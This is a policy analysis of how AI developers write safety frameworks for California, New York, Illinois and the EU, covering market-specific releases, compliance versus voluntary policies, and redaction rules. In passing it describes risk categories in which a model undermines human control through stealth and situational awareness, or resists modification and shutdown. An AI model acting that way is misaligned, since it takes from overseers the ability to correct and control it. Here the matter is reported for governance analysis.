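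Access to frontier models already varies. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* describes several models that companies released only to selected organisations in early 2026, and reports that American export controls led Anthropic to pull two of its models, Fable and Mythos. The same published promise to limit who can use a dangerous capability may therefore affect a hospital in Ohio quite differently from one in Lyon.

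Incident reporting is the easiest part to divide by jurisdiction, since each authority has its own form and deadline. OpenAI's framework provides for checking each incident against the applicable laws and sending reports to the appropriate authorities. Repairs are harder to divide, because if an investigation finds a fault in the model itself, a new version would normally fix it for every customer.

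### Liability attaches to promises, not readers

Californian officials can read the promises a developer makes for Europe. The developer still has a reason to keep those promises separate from the ones it makes for California, because it can try to stop the European promises from becoming enforceable in California.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so anything in that document can become a legal duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. That uncertainty discourages precise promises. The statute, as Public.Law reproduces it, excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the same section has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework.

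Suppose the company that would spend $200,000 on one document and $500,000 on two is asked by Europe for four promises that California does not require. Suppose also that each promise has a one-in-ten chance in any year of being broken in a way that draws the full Californian fine of $1 million. Putting all four into a shared framework adds an expected $400,000, which raises the cost of one document to $600,000 and gives the company a reason to write two. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. At that figure the added liability would have been $4 million, and the case for two documents much stronger. Higher fines make a company more likely to keep the promises in its framework, but also more careful about which promises it includes.

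A company can separate its legal duties from its more ambitious practices without writing a document for each country. OpenAI says it designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further. Its stated reasons for the division include wanting room to advance the science and to use different definitions of risk. Whatever its reasons, one public document covers legal duties in two jurisdictions, and more ambitious practices can stay outside it.

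Moving a promise into a voluntary policy only partly protects a developer from liability. California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the framework, so a developer that describes a safeguard it doesn't have may be liable even if the description appears elsewhere. But a company that sincerely promises a test in March and skips it in October has not obviously lied. If the promise was in its framework, the state could simply allege that the company failed to comply with it.

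Knowing about a fault can also create liability. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that if a company's European risk checks uncover a fault, American courts may decide that it had good reason to expect the same fault at home. That should push the company to fix the fault everywhere. More speculatively, they add, it might push the company to make its European products different enough that what it learns about them doesn't apply elsewhere. This second course looks impractical for a frontier model, because the company would need another model, and the model is the expensive part. The first effect is therefore probably stronger, and is one way a European duty to look for risks could help Americans.

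### When a single text becomes less likely, or less useful

This argument assumes that the developer stays in the strict market. A duty to publish is unlikely to make it leave, because publishing a document costs far less than losing the sales there. Other rules might, and GovAI found that companies had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU, mostly because of regulation. A company that withholds one model avoids producing a European report on it, but still needs a framework for the models it sells in the EU.

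It matters more that the duty is to publish. If the fuller text goes only to a regulator, the company with $30 million of valuable details can protect them by sending that text to the authority and posting a different version, at a cost of $300,000 for the second draft. Siegmann and Anderljung simplified their model by assuming that a product which meets the strict rule also meets everyone else's. Frameworks don't fit that assumption, because California is stricter about publication and Europe about content. A single public framework that met the stricter law on each point would include the forecasts of future risk tiers that Europe requires. No law requires companies to publish those forecasts, and a company can avoid doing so by writing one text for the public and another for the AI Office.

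Encouragement might lead companies to publish some of that material. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, notes that the European Code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation but can't compel them to. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than other companies, though this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign. The Index judged that the policy had so far had minimal effect, since the Code appeared midway through the assessment and penalties weren't yet in force.

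A document can also serve every market because it says very little. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the research group AI Accountability Lab, examined a different kind of document, the training data summaries that developers publish under the EU AI Act, and found that they tended to use unclear language. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it did.

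Companies face the same temptation with safety frameworks. The company with four risky European promises could write a second document for $300,000 a year, or change "will test" to "may test" in the first one for nothing. The vaguer wording would remove most of the liability in California, but also most of the value in Europe. New York's demand for detail discourages this, but until a regulator rejects a framework for vagueness, making a promise vaguer will often be cheaper than writing a second document.

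## How often do companies split their products by market?

Large AI companies usually release a new language model in Europe when they release it in the United States. In a June 2026 study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, GovAI found that the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the US.

### How GovAI counted delays

The releases run from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI used the American release as the baseline, counting a model as delayed if it reached the EU or the UK later and as withheld if it never arrived. The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely primary cause of each delay or withholding, while accepting that other causes might have contributed.

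GovAI found 68 cases in which a company held a model back from the EU or the UK. This total seems to count the two markets separately, because 11 per cent and 7 per cent of 375 releases add up to about 67. If so, there were 750 combinations of release and market, and companies held a model back in about one in eleven of them. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Its summary gives no primary cause for the remaining three.

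Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Companies had more trouble with models that work with images, audio or live video than with text models. The UK had fewer delays than the EU, even though their data protection laws are much the same. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. The EU's power to enforce its rules seems to have led companies to keep some products out of Europe, whereas Bradford treats such power as helping a rule spread.

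Of the four companies, Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK, so the overall figures overstate how often the other three did so. Anthropic launched its Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU 71 days late, while the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model capabilities. But EU developers could use the model from the start through its API, which lets other software send it requests. Users in the UK never had to wait for whichever model ranked highest.

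Delays generally became rarer over the eight years, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial, with experienced compliance staff and more reason to sell widely, or that regulators had made the rules clearer. If clearer rules explain the change, uncertainty had kept some models out of a market, and companies stopped splitting their markets once they knew what the rules required.

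### What a count of releases misses

GovAI had to infer the causes from public sources, and companies have reasons not to be fully candid in public. A company short of computing power, for example, might prefer to blame EU regulation. The count also gives short delays the same weight as permanent absences, and minor models the same weight as flagship models.

Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that companies blame the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the largest online platforms), the AI Act or data protection law, depending on the tool. GovAI found no strong evidence that any regulation other than data protection had held back a model. These accounts could both be right if the Digital Markets Act mostly affects features and services built around the models, because a model released in Europe on time with one function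 switched off would not count as delayed.

The study provides little evidence about how companies will behave under the AI Act, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

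Simultaneous releases are also weak evidence that European rules have spread. Suppose a company removes personal data from its training set to satisfy a European regulator, then launches the model everywhere on the same day. GovAI's count would show no delay, just as it would if no European rule had affected the model. If the company cancelled the model worldwide, the count would leave it out, because there would be no American release to compare.

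Evidence about other companies is thinner. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an article by an outside contributor to The Brussels Times, says some American firms responded to recent EU laws by redesigning only their European services or making separate European versions, but it names no firms and gives no count. As a sign of the opposite trend, it cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that cited the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. But a foreign company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act anyway, and mentioning it in a disclosure doesn't show that the company follows it worldwide.

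### Llama's image models in Europe

Meta's Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models from 2024, shows how easily a company can divide a product by market. Meta let Europeans download the small text-only models but withheld the multimodal ones, which work with images as well as text. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice blocking EU downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributes the restriction to concerns about complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

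Meta added a clause to its acceptable use policy that denied a licence to individuals domiciled in the EU and to companies with their principal place of business there. It did not train a separate model for Europe, and it used the same clause for Llama 4.

The clause divides Meta's market by who wants to build with its multimodal models, and many Europeans can still use them through someone else's product. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company in Paris can't build on the models, but a company in Texas can build a product on them and sell it in Paris, and people there can use it. An engineer who lives in Munich can work with the models for the Texan company, but not on her own project. If Meta was worried about the personal data in its training set, the clause did not change how it had trained the models, for Europeans or anyone else.

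Llama's weights are files, so someone in the United States could send them to someone in France as easily as a PDF. The recipient would still have no licence to use them, whereas nobody needs a licence to read a model card.

### An order that Anthropic could not confine

A company's ability to split a product also depends on how a rule defines who it covers. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign staff. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. The company argued that the scope of the order left it no choice (Fortune, 2026).

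Anthropic was already dividing customers in another way. According to its *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offered Fable for general use, with extra classifiers that restrict work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It gave Mythos, which lacks those restrictions, only to vetted partners. The company could probably also have blocked users abroad by checking their locations. But a location check can't show whether someone in Chicago is an American citizen, and the order, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, required Anthropic to act at once.

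This looks like Bradford's technical non-divisibility, at least in the short term. With more time, Anthropic might have checked customers' passports, and the obstacle would then have been cost. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The US government's demand therefore seems to have changed the product for users outside the United States as well. GovAI thinks American security concerns may now limit European access to frontier models more than regulation does.

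### Who could read about a model they could not use?

Anthropic kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability, but published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the card is 244 pages long and is Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling.

Twelve American technology companies and about 40 other organisations received Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model and published the results. The Decoder points to Europe's lack of a public body with the British institute's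 technical staff and contacts. It doesn't blame overregulation, since Anthropic had signed the European Code of Practice.

There is no sign that Anthropic split access to the card by market in the same way. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, published on its British website, quotes the card's warnings, and The Decoder's account of Europe's exclusion mentions no trouble reading it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency, ENISA, was testing a later version, Mythos 5, in September. That was five months after the first Mythos card went online. Anthropic did not cause all of the delay, since it had granted access three months earlier, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. In September, ENISA still did not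 have the newest version, 5.1.

The restriction may also have limited what the company had to tell European officials. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the European market. This is debatable, because EU guidelines treat some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. If she was right, Anthropic had no binding duty to send the AI Office a fuller account, and the office might have had little more information than the public. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would secure access to Mythos if necessary, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

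The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 remained in use while the models were unavailable to all customers. During that time, on 25 June, Anthropic corrected the card's summary of alignment risk, the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, from "low" to "very low". The export order applied to the models, so foreign nationals could presumably still read about them. The card also has sections on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, so officials in countries that couldn't test the models could learn something from Britain's findings.

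The evidence on Llama's image models is more limited but supports the same conclusion. The notice on Hugging Face blocked downloads from the EU and directed visitors to Meta's policy and FAQ. A developer in Paris could therefore read Meta's explanation for the restriction, and probably the model's description, but couldn't download the model.

Companies write separate documents for places where people have different legal rights. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found three ways they do this. OpenAI has a European version of its privacy policy, Anthropic has a section for residents of Brazil within its general policy, and Meta has separate AI terms for the UK. A person in Ohio can read all of these, even though the rights they describe may not apply to her.

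Companies can therefore split both products and documents by market, but they released about nine in ten models in the EU without doing so. In practice, products and documents differ by degree in how far they can be split. The difference is clearest when a company does split them, because a reader in Ohio can open OpenAI's European privacy policy, but a start-up in Paris can't get a licence for Llama's image models.

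## Have developers published one framework or several?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a compliance framework, written to satisfy named laws, and a separate voluntary policy. Neither has written separate frameworks for California and Europe. Google and Meta each keep everything in one document. So far, the main split in the published text is between legal and voluntary material, not between jurisdictions.

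The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares many of these documents, but it uses older ones for OpenAI and xAI than the table below does.

| Developer and document | Date | Laws named | Risks covered | Voluntary policy beside it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | SB 53; EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Yes: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) |
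| **Anthropic:** Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025, updated March 2026 | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" | Same four areas, with sabotage added to loss of control; manipulation only since the update | Yes: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| **Google:** Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 | None in its main provisions | Same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | No, one document |
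| **Meta:** Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | April 2026 | None in its main provisions | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | No, one document |
| **xAI:** Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 2025, new edition June 2026 | SB 53, in the December edition | Malicious use and loss of control, in xAI's August 2025 policy | Unclear: the August 2025 policy may have been a predecessor |
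| **DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral** | No public framework as of July 2026 | | | |

Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the twelve companies that METR compared in December 2025, also had policies online before SB 53 took effect.

### How OpenAI fitted two laws into one text

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the complete framework that SB 53 requires in California. In the EU, OpenAI presents the same document as the public summary of its Safety & Security Framework, which the AI Office can access under the Code but the public cannot read. OpenAI has at least three texts on severe risk, two of them public. If OpenAI does write differently for Europe, the difference may be in the unpublished text.

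Where the laws differ, OpenAI mostly chose definitions wide enough for both. Its entry on loss of control begins with people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, which is the broad danger the European Code covers. It then adds, from SB 53, conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk "includes" incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so California's threshold becomes an example of a severe risk, not the minimum. OpenAI also notes that its "Safety and Security Model Report" is what California calls a transparency report.

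Merging the laws worked less well for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. For manipulation, it describes no tiers and says only, in one paragraph, that its approach is exploratory. A reader in California can learn that OpenAI regards election interference as a systemic risk, but not how capable a model would have to be before OpenAI acted.

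Other companies that cover manipulation have gone further. Google has one exploratory threshold, for a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's compliance framework has two exploratory tiers, one for a model that helps build a campaign's infrastructure and one for a model that runs the campaign and adapts its techniques by itself.

OpenAI dropped manipulation from its plans and later restored it. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* records that in October 2023 the company intended to track persuasion as a frontier risk. By April 2025 the Preparedness Framework tracked only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Manipulation returned in May 2026, in OpenAI's Californian framework. European law is the most likely reason, since the European Code requires its inclusion and California doesn't.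 This is de facto spread of a kind, but only of a heading and a definition. The framework sets no threshold for manipulation, so it is hard to say what conduct has spread with them.

OpenAI's two public documents also set different thresholds for harm. The voluntary one, the *Preparedness Framework*, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would fall far below that threshold, though it would be five times the size of the example in the legal document.

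The practical gap is probably smaller than this suggests. OpenAI says in the Preparedness Framework that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations. The same tests of a model's biological knowledge could therefore be used for both documents.

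### Anthropic's two documents overlap without matching

Anthropic published its compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use this framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company thinks best practice should be.

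The Future of Life Institute marks harmful manipulation as new in the March 2026 edition. SB 53 had not changed in the meantime, but the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the AI Act's rules in August. The institute doesn't report Anthropic's reason for the addition. European law again looks like the best explanation, especially since Anthropic says it meets the requirements of California, New York and the EU through public documents, including this one.

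Anthropic's compliance framework, written for regulators, covers some risks that its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy does not. According to GovAI, when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, which had been under active assessment but were never a formal category. The compliance framework covers all of these subjects, and it is the only one of the two documents with thresholds for cyberattacks, which it divides into two tiers.

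The two Anthropic texts also use the term "catastrophic risk" differently. In the compliance framework it follows the statutory thresholds, while in the voluntary policy it refers to the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An accident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under the compliance framework but not under the voluntary policy.

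The voluntary policy commits Anthropic to more public disclosure than the law requires. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses overall risk and explains its decisions to go ahead. The reports cover publicly released models and internal ones that Anthropic believes pose significant additional risk. GovAI found their contents broadly consistent with what SB 53 requires companies to send to the state each quarter and what the European Code requires them to report to the AI Office. The policy therefore gives readers in any country a kind of information that Californian law provides only to state officials.

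### Google and Meta kept one document

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version of a policy that dates from May 2024, and Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest in July 2026. Its main provisions don't present it as a response to any statute. The closest it comes to doing so is in a footnote about wider discussion of safety frameworks, which links to Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 document.

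The law has probably still influenced Google's wording. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Google promises to reassess an updated model if its new abilities "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risks. The shared language very likely comes from the European Code. Unlike OpenAI's promise, Google's applies to external releases in general. If Google acts on it, people outside Europe will benefit from a procedure that European officials helped to design.

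Google also fits two levels of harm into one document. Version 3.1 introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but fall below the existing thresholds for severe ones. One covers weapons, and another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. Google doesn't say that it added the lower levels because of the law, but they could help with a problem OpenAI and Anthropic also face, which is that statutes define catastrophe at a much lower level of harm than company policies did. The weakness is that Google never explains where "significant" ends and "severe" begins, whereas SB 53 at least gives figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion.

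Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is also a single document. It leaves out manipulation, which is consistent with Meta's refusal to sign the European Code, though the AI Act still requires Meta to assess systemic risks. Other parts closely follow American law. Meta promises to assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models and, "as appropriate", to give the relevant authorities a summary. It also promises to publish a report with each frontier release, covering its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead.

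Some of these commitments go beyond what any of the American laws requires. Meta says it will publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave, including on honesty and accepting shutdown, then test the model against it and publish the results. OpenAI or Anthropic might have put such a promise in a voluntary policy, but Meta put it alongside its legal commitments, where a Californian official could more easily argue that the company has to keep it.

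xAI's document has the plainest link to one state. xAI (2025) declared that its framework "complies with" SB 53, two days before the law took effect, and xAI (2026) issued a new edition effective 30 June. Its policy from August 2025 had defined catastrophic malicious use as an event with more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 sets the number of deaths and serious injuries at more than 50, so xAI could not have relied on the old definition alone.

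When a developer publishes several documents, it is harder for outsiders to know which one to judge. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 comparison of safety frameworks used xAI's August 2025 policy, although xAI had published its SB 53 framework seven months before the comparison. It also used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rather than the legal document that appeared six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute criticised xAI for having no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The newer framework may also lack such a procedure, but the comparison doesn't establish whether it does. If specialists who grade these companies twice a year can use a superseded or non-binding text, an official in a small foreign ministry could easily do the same.

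### Developers with nothing to read

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the three Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute examined, have no public safety framework. METR's December 2025 index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names two more Chinese companies without one, 01.AI and Minimax. Both had agreed to the Seoul commitments, as had Z.ai under its older name, Zhipu.

All three companies in the institute's comparison have signed a set of AI safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. The signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", outline how they identify and reduce risks, and strengthen their assessment of misuse in frontier fields. These shared promises are high-level and don't specify what Alibaba would do if one of its models could help someone make a pathogen.

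Foreign disclosure laws have not filled the gap, partly because of which developers they cover. By the estimates CSIS used, no Chinese company was above SB 53's computing threshold in May 2026, and SB 53 does not require a company below that threshold to publish a framework, however many Californians use its models. The EU's lower threshold may cover more of them, but the Code requires a public summary only in some circumstances.

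Distance from developers is only part of the problem. Mistral, the leading developer in Paris, is based in the EU and signed the Seoul commitments, yet it has no public framework like those that Parisians can read from Californian companies. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies on safety.

### Why keep legal duties in a separate document?

Anthropic uses separate documents where the law goes further than its safety policy or differs from it, partly to keep the policy focused. It writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the policy may satisfy some regulatory requirements, but that it wants to limit the policy to the most central measures instead of expanding it "to address every obligation we face". Each statute has its own definitions, deadlines and list of topics, so a policy that covered them all would become longer and harder to follow with each new law.

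A separate legal text is also easier to check. A Californian official can go through the ten topics in SB 53 one by one without deciding whether a paragraph about research ambitions is a promise. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and material updates go to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. This procedure is sensible for a document that can lead to fines, but it is slow for trying out new ideas about measuring risk.

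Anthropic has used its freedom to revise the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists four editions between September 2023 and May 2025. Anthropic published five more in 2026, all after it had moved its legal duties out of the policy. That separation may have made quick revision easier, though the pace of AI development in 2026 would have been reason enough to revise so often.

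Some researchers at GovAI think OpenAI and Anthropic did not need to split their frameworks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by one of these researchers, tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document. The post refers to an earlier argument against separation without repeating the reasons, but Google's document is fairly good evidence that separation is unnecessary. It combines legal and voluntary material, covers more than one level of harm, and leaves room for exploratory thresholds that Google openly expects to change. Meta also uses a single document.

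Readers also have to work out which of two documents contains a promise and which definition of catastrophe applies to it.

 

Google's approach has its own weakness, because material from a voluntary policy can make the legal commitments less firm. Google says it may treat the added risk from releasing a model as low if rivals already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards. It may also accept weaker protection of a model's weights if that protection matches what others do, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. When these candid remarks about competition appear in a framework that SB 53 obliges the company to follow, they are also exceptions it could rely on.

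### Did separation make promises easier to drop?

The sequence of events at Anthropic looks suspicious. In December 2025 the company moved its legal duties into a new document and welcomed SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. On 24 February 2026 it rewrote its voluntary policy and, citing competition, dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also turned its most demanding future security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

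Anthropic defended the change openly, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, and that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. GovAI's reviewers were rather negative at first but became more positive, partly because of the new Risk Reports and partly because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors do. Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". That overstates what the policy says, but the warning is fair because Anthropic can rewrite the document five times in six months.

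Comparison with other companies suggests that separation was not the main cause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and two of the four have no separate compliance framework. OpenAI's voluntary policy has allowed it to adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases since April 2025, more than a year before it published its legal document. The conditions include publicly acknowledging the adjustment and keeping its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers. Competition explains all four cases better than the number of documents does.

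Including the pause commitment in the legal framework would not have stopped Anthropic from removing it, because SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it posts material changes within 30 days. Before the removal, however, keeping the commitment in a separate document limited what California could allege. If Anthropic had released a model in January 2026 in breach of the commitment, California could have alleged a failure to follow the framework only if the framework contained the commitment. Even then, the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones.

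The legal text is sometimes firmer than the voluntary one. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which was written to meet "baseline" requirements, OpenAI says that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, and it makes no exception there for what competitors do. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the difference is mostly in the wording.

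*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the commitments of twelve developers so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. It calculated that a company adopting every competitor's best practice would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Many of the commitments had so little substance that they could hardly be weakened.

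Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments over the past two years. It blames the lack of any outside standard, since in its view no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. On this view, who decides what goes into a company's documents matters more than whether it has one or two.

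Separation could still do harm more slowly, by weakening future laws. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. If legislators keep modeling laws on company practice, removing the strongest promises from a voluntary policy this year would leave them less to copy next year. California's proposals of November 2026 would end that dependence by having the state set the baseline itself.

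## Can redaction give readers in different places different documents?

A developer that posts one framework for everyone could still try to give readers different versions by redacting it, or removing passages before release. It can withhold a passage from the public but show it to a regulator, and it can show one regulator more than another. But it can hardly publish a passage in one country and keep it from people in another, because anyone can copy what a company posts online.

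### What each law lets a developer cut

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the documents it has to publish, such as its framework and transparency reports, where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction in the published version and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it wants to protect. It must also keep the removed text for five years. For example, a company that redacts an account of where it stores its model weights could write that it has removed two paragraphs on server locations to protect its cybersecurity.

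A cut has to be necessary, so a developer can't remove text just because it is embarrassing. But the developer first decides what is necessary, and no official has to approve the cuts before publication. If the attorney general later thought that a company had removed too much, the state could sue it for failing to publish a compliant document. The five-year rule should mean that the removed text still exists if the cuts are disputed.

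The clause protects the developer's own trade secrets and doesn't mention anyone else's. Martinez, in a law review post, points out that developers often use other companies' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements, and now have to reconcile those agreements with the duty to publish. Suppose a developer tests its model on a laboratory's confidential set of biology questions, and reporting the results would reveal some of them. A contract with the laboratory is not a federal or state law, so to redact the questions the developer might have to argue that trade secret law forbids publishing them, or that publishing them would endanger the public.

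The list also omits foreign law. If a French statute forbade a company to publish a passage, the company couldn't cite that statute as grounds for redacting the passage in California. It would have to justify the redaction on another ground or break one of the two laws.

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* copy the clause almost word for word, including the five years. The two states differ from California in who else might see the full text. If New York's new office uses its power to make developers send it their frameworks, it could probably ask for complete copies, because the right to redact covers only what a developer publishes.

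Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and the auditor can read the unredacted version of everything they publish under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then redacts the auditor's report before posting it and sends the state the redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but only with redactions, so a private auditor will see more than the government that required the audit. However, the Act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

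Europe allows more cuts in the public text but fewer in the regulator's copy. The European Commission's Code of Practice permits "removals" from public summaries to avoid undermining safety or security measures and to protect "sensitive commercial information". That phrase is probably broader than "trade secrets", since a company could call its negotiations with a large customer sensitive even if it had no secret method to protect. The Code does not require companies to mark or explain removals, so readers can't tell whether a short summary has been cut.

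The AI Office gets the framework unredacted. It also gets Model Reports unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions, and those laws don't have to be European. If American law barred a company from showing foreigners the results of testing its model for nuclear weapons risks, the company could withhold those results from the AI Office even though an American agency had read them.

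### One passage under two laws

Suppose a sentence in a company's framework gives the share of dangerous biology requests that the company's filter misses. The company is subject to the laws of two countries, A and B. The table shows who can read the sentence under each combination of rules, if the company redacts everything the rules allow.

| | **B requires publication** | **B requires only a private filing** |
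|---|---|---|
| **A allows the cut** | Everyone | B's regulator, and no member of the public |
| **A requires publication** | Everyone | Everyone |

If country A allows a company to redact a sentence and country B requires the company to publish it, the company has to post the sentence for B, and readers in A can open the same page. The company could lawfully redact the sentence in a separate copy for A, but this would hide nothing. The narrower right to redact therefore limits what the company can keep from readers in both countries.

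If B requires only a private filing, the company cuts the sentence from the public text and sends the full version to B's regulator. Officials in A see the full version only if A has its own filing rule, and neither country's public sees the sentence. Whatever combination of rules the two countries adopt, their publics see the same text.

When a company redacts a passage as SB 53 allows, and that passage is also in its European framework, officials in Brussels can read it but California's officials and the public in California and the EU cannot.

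The three American states use the same wording, so they could conflict only in how they interpret it. A California court might accept that the filter's miss rate is a trade secret while a New York court disagrees. The company would then have to publish the figure for New York, and the California ruling would do little to keep it secret.

A company needs permission to cut something from its framework only if a law requires the framework to include it. SB 53 doesn't require forecasts of when a model will reach the next risk tier, for example, so a developer can leave them out of its California framework without marking the omission or giving a reason.

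To confine a text to its own citizens, a government would have to control the copies, much as Illinois lets developers control the copies their auditors use. If people could read a document only in a government office, without a phone or a notebook, its contents would mostly stay there. Under the American laws, frameworks go online instead.

### Marked cuts in real documents

The best-documented examples of marked redaction come from risk reports, not from frameworks or model cards. This may be because a framework can describe a safeguard in general terms from the start, whereas a risk report has to support its conclusions with evidence, some of which is sensitive.

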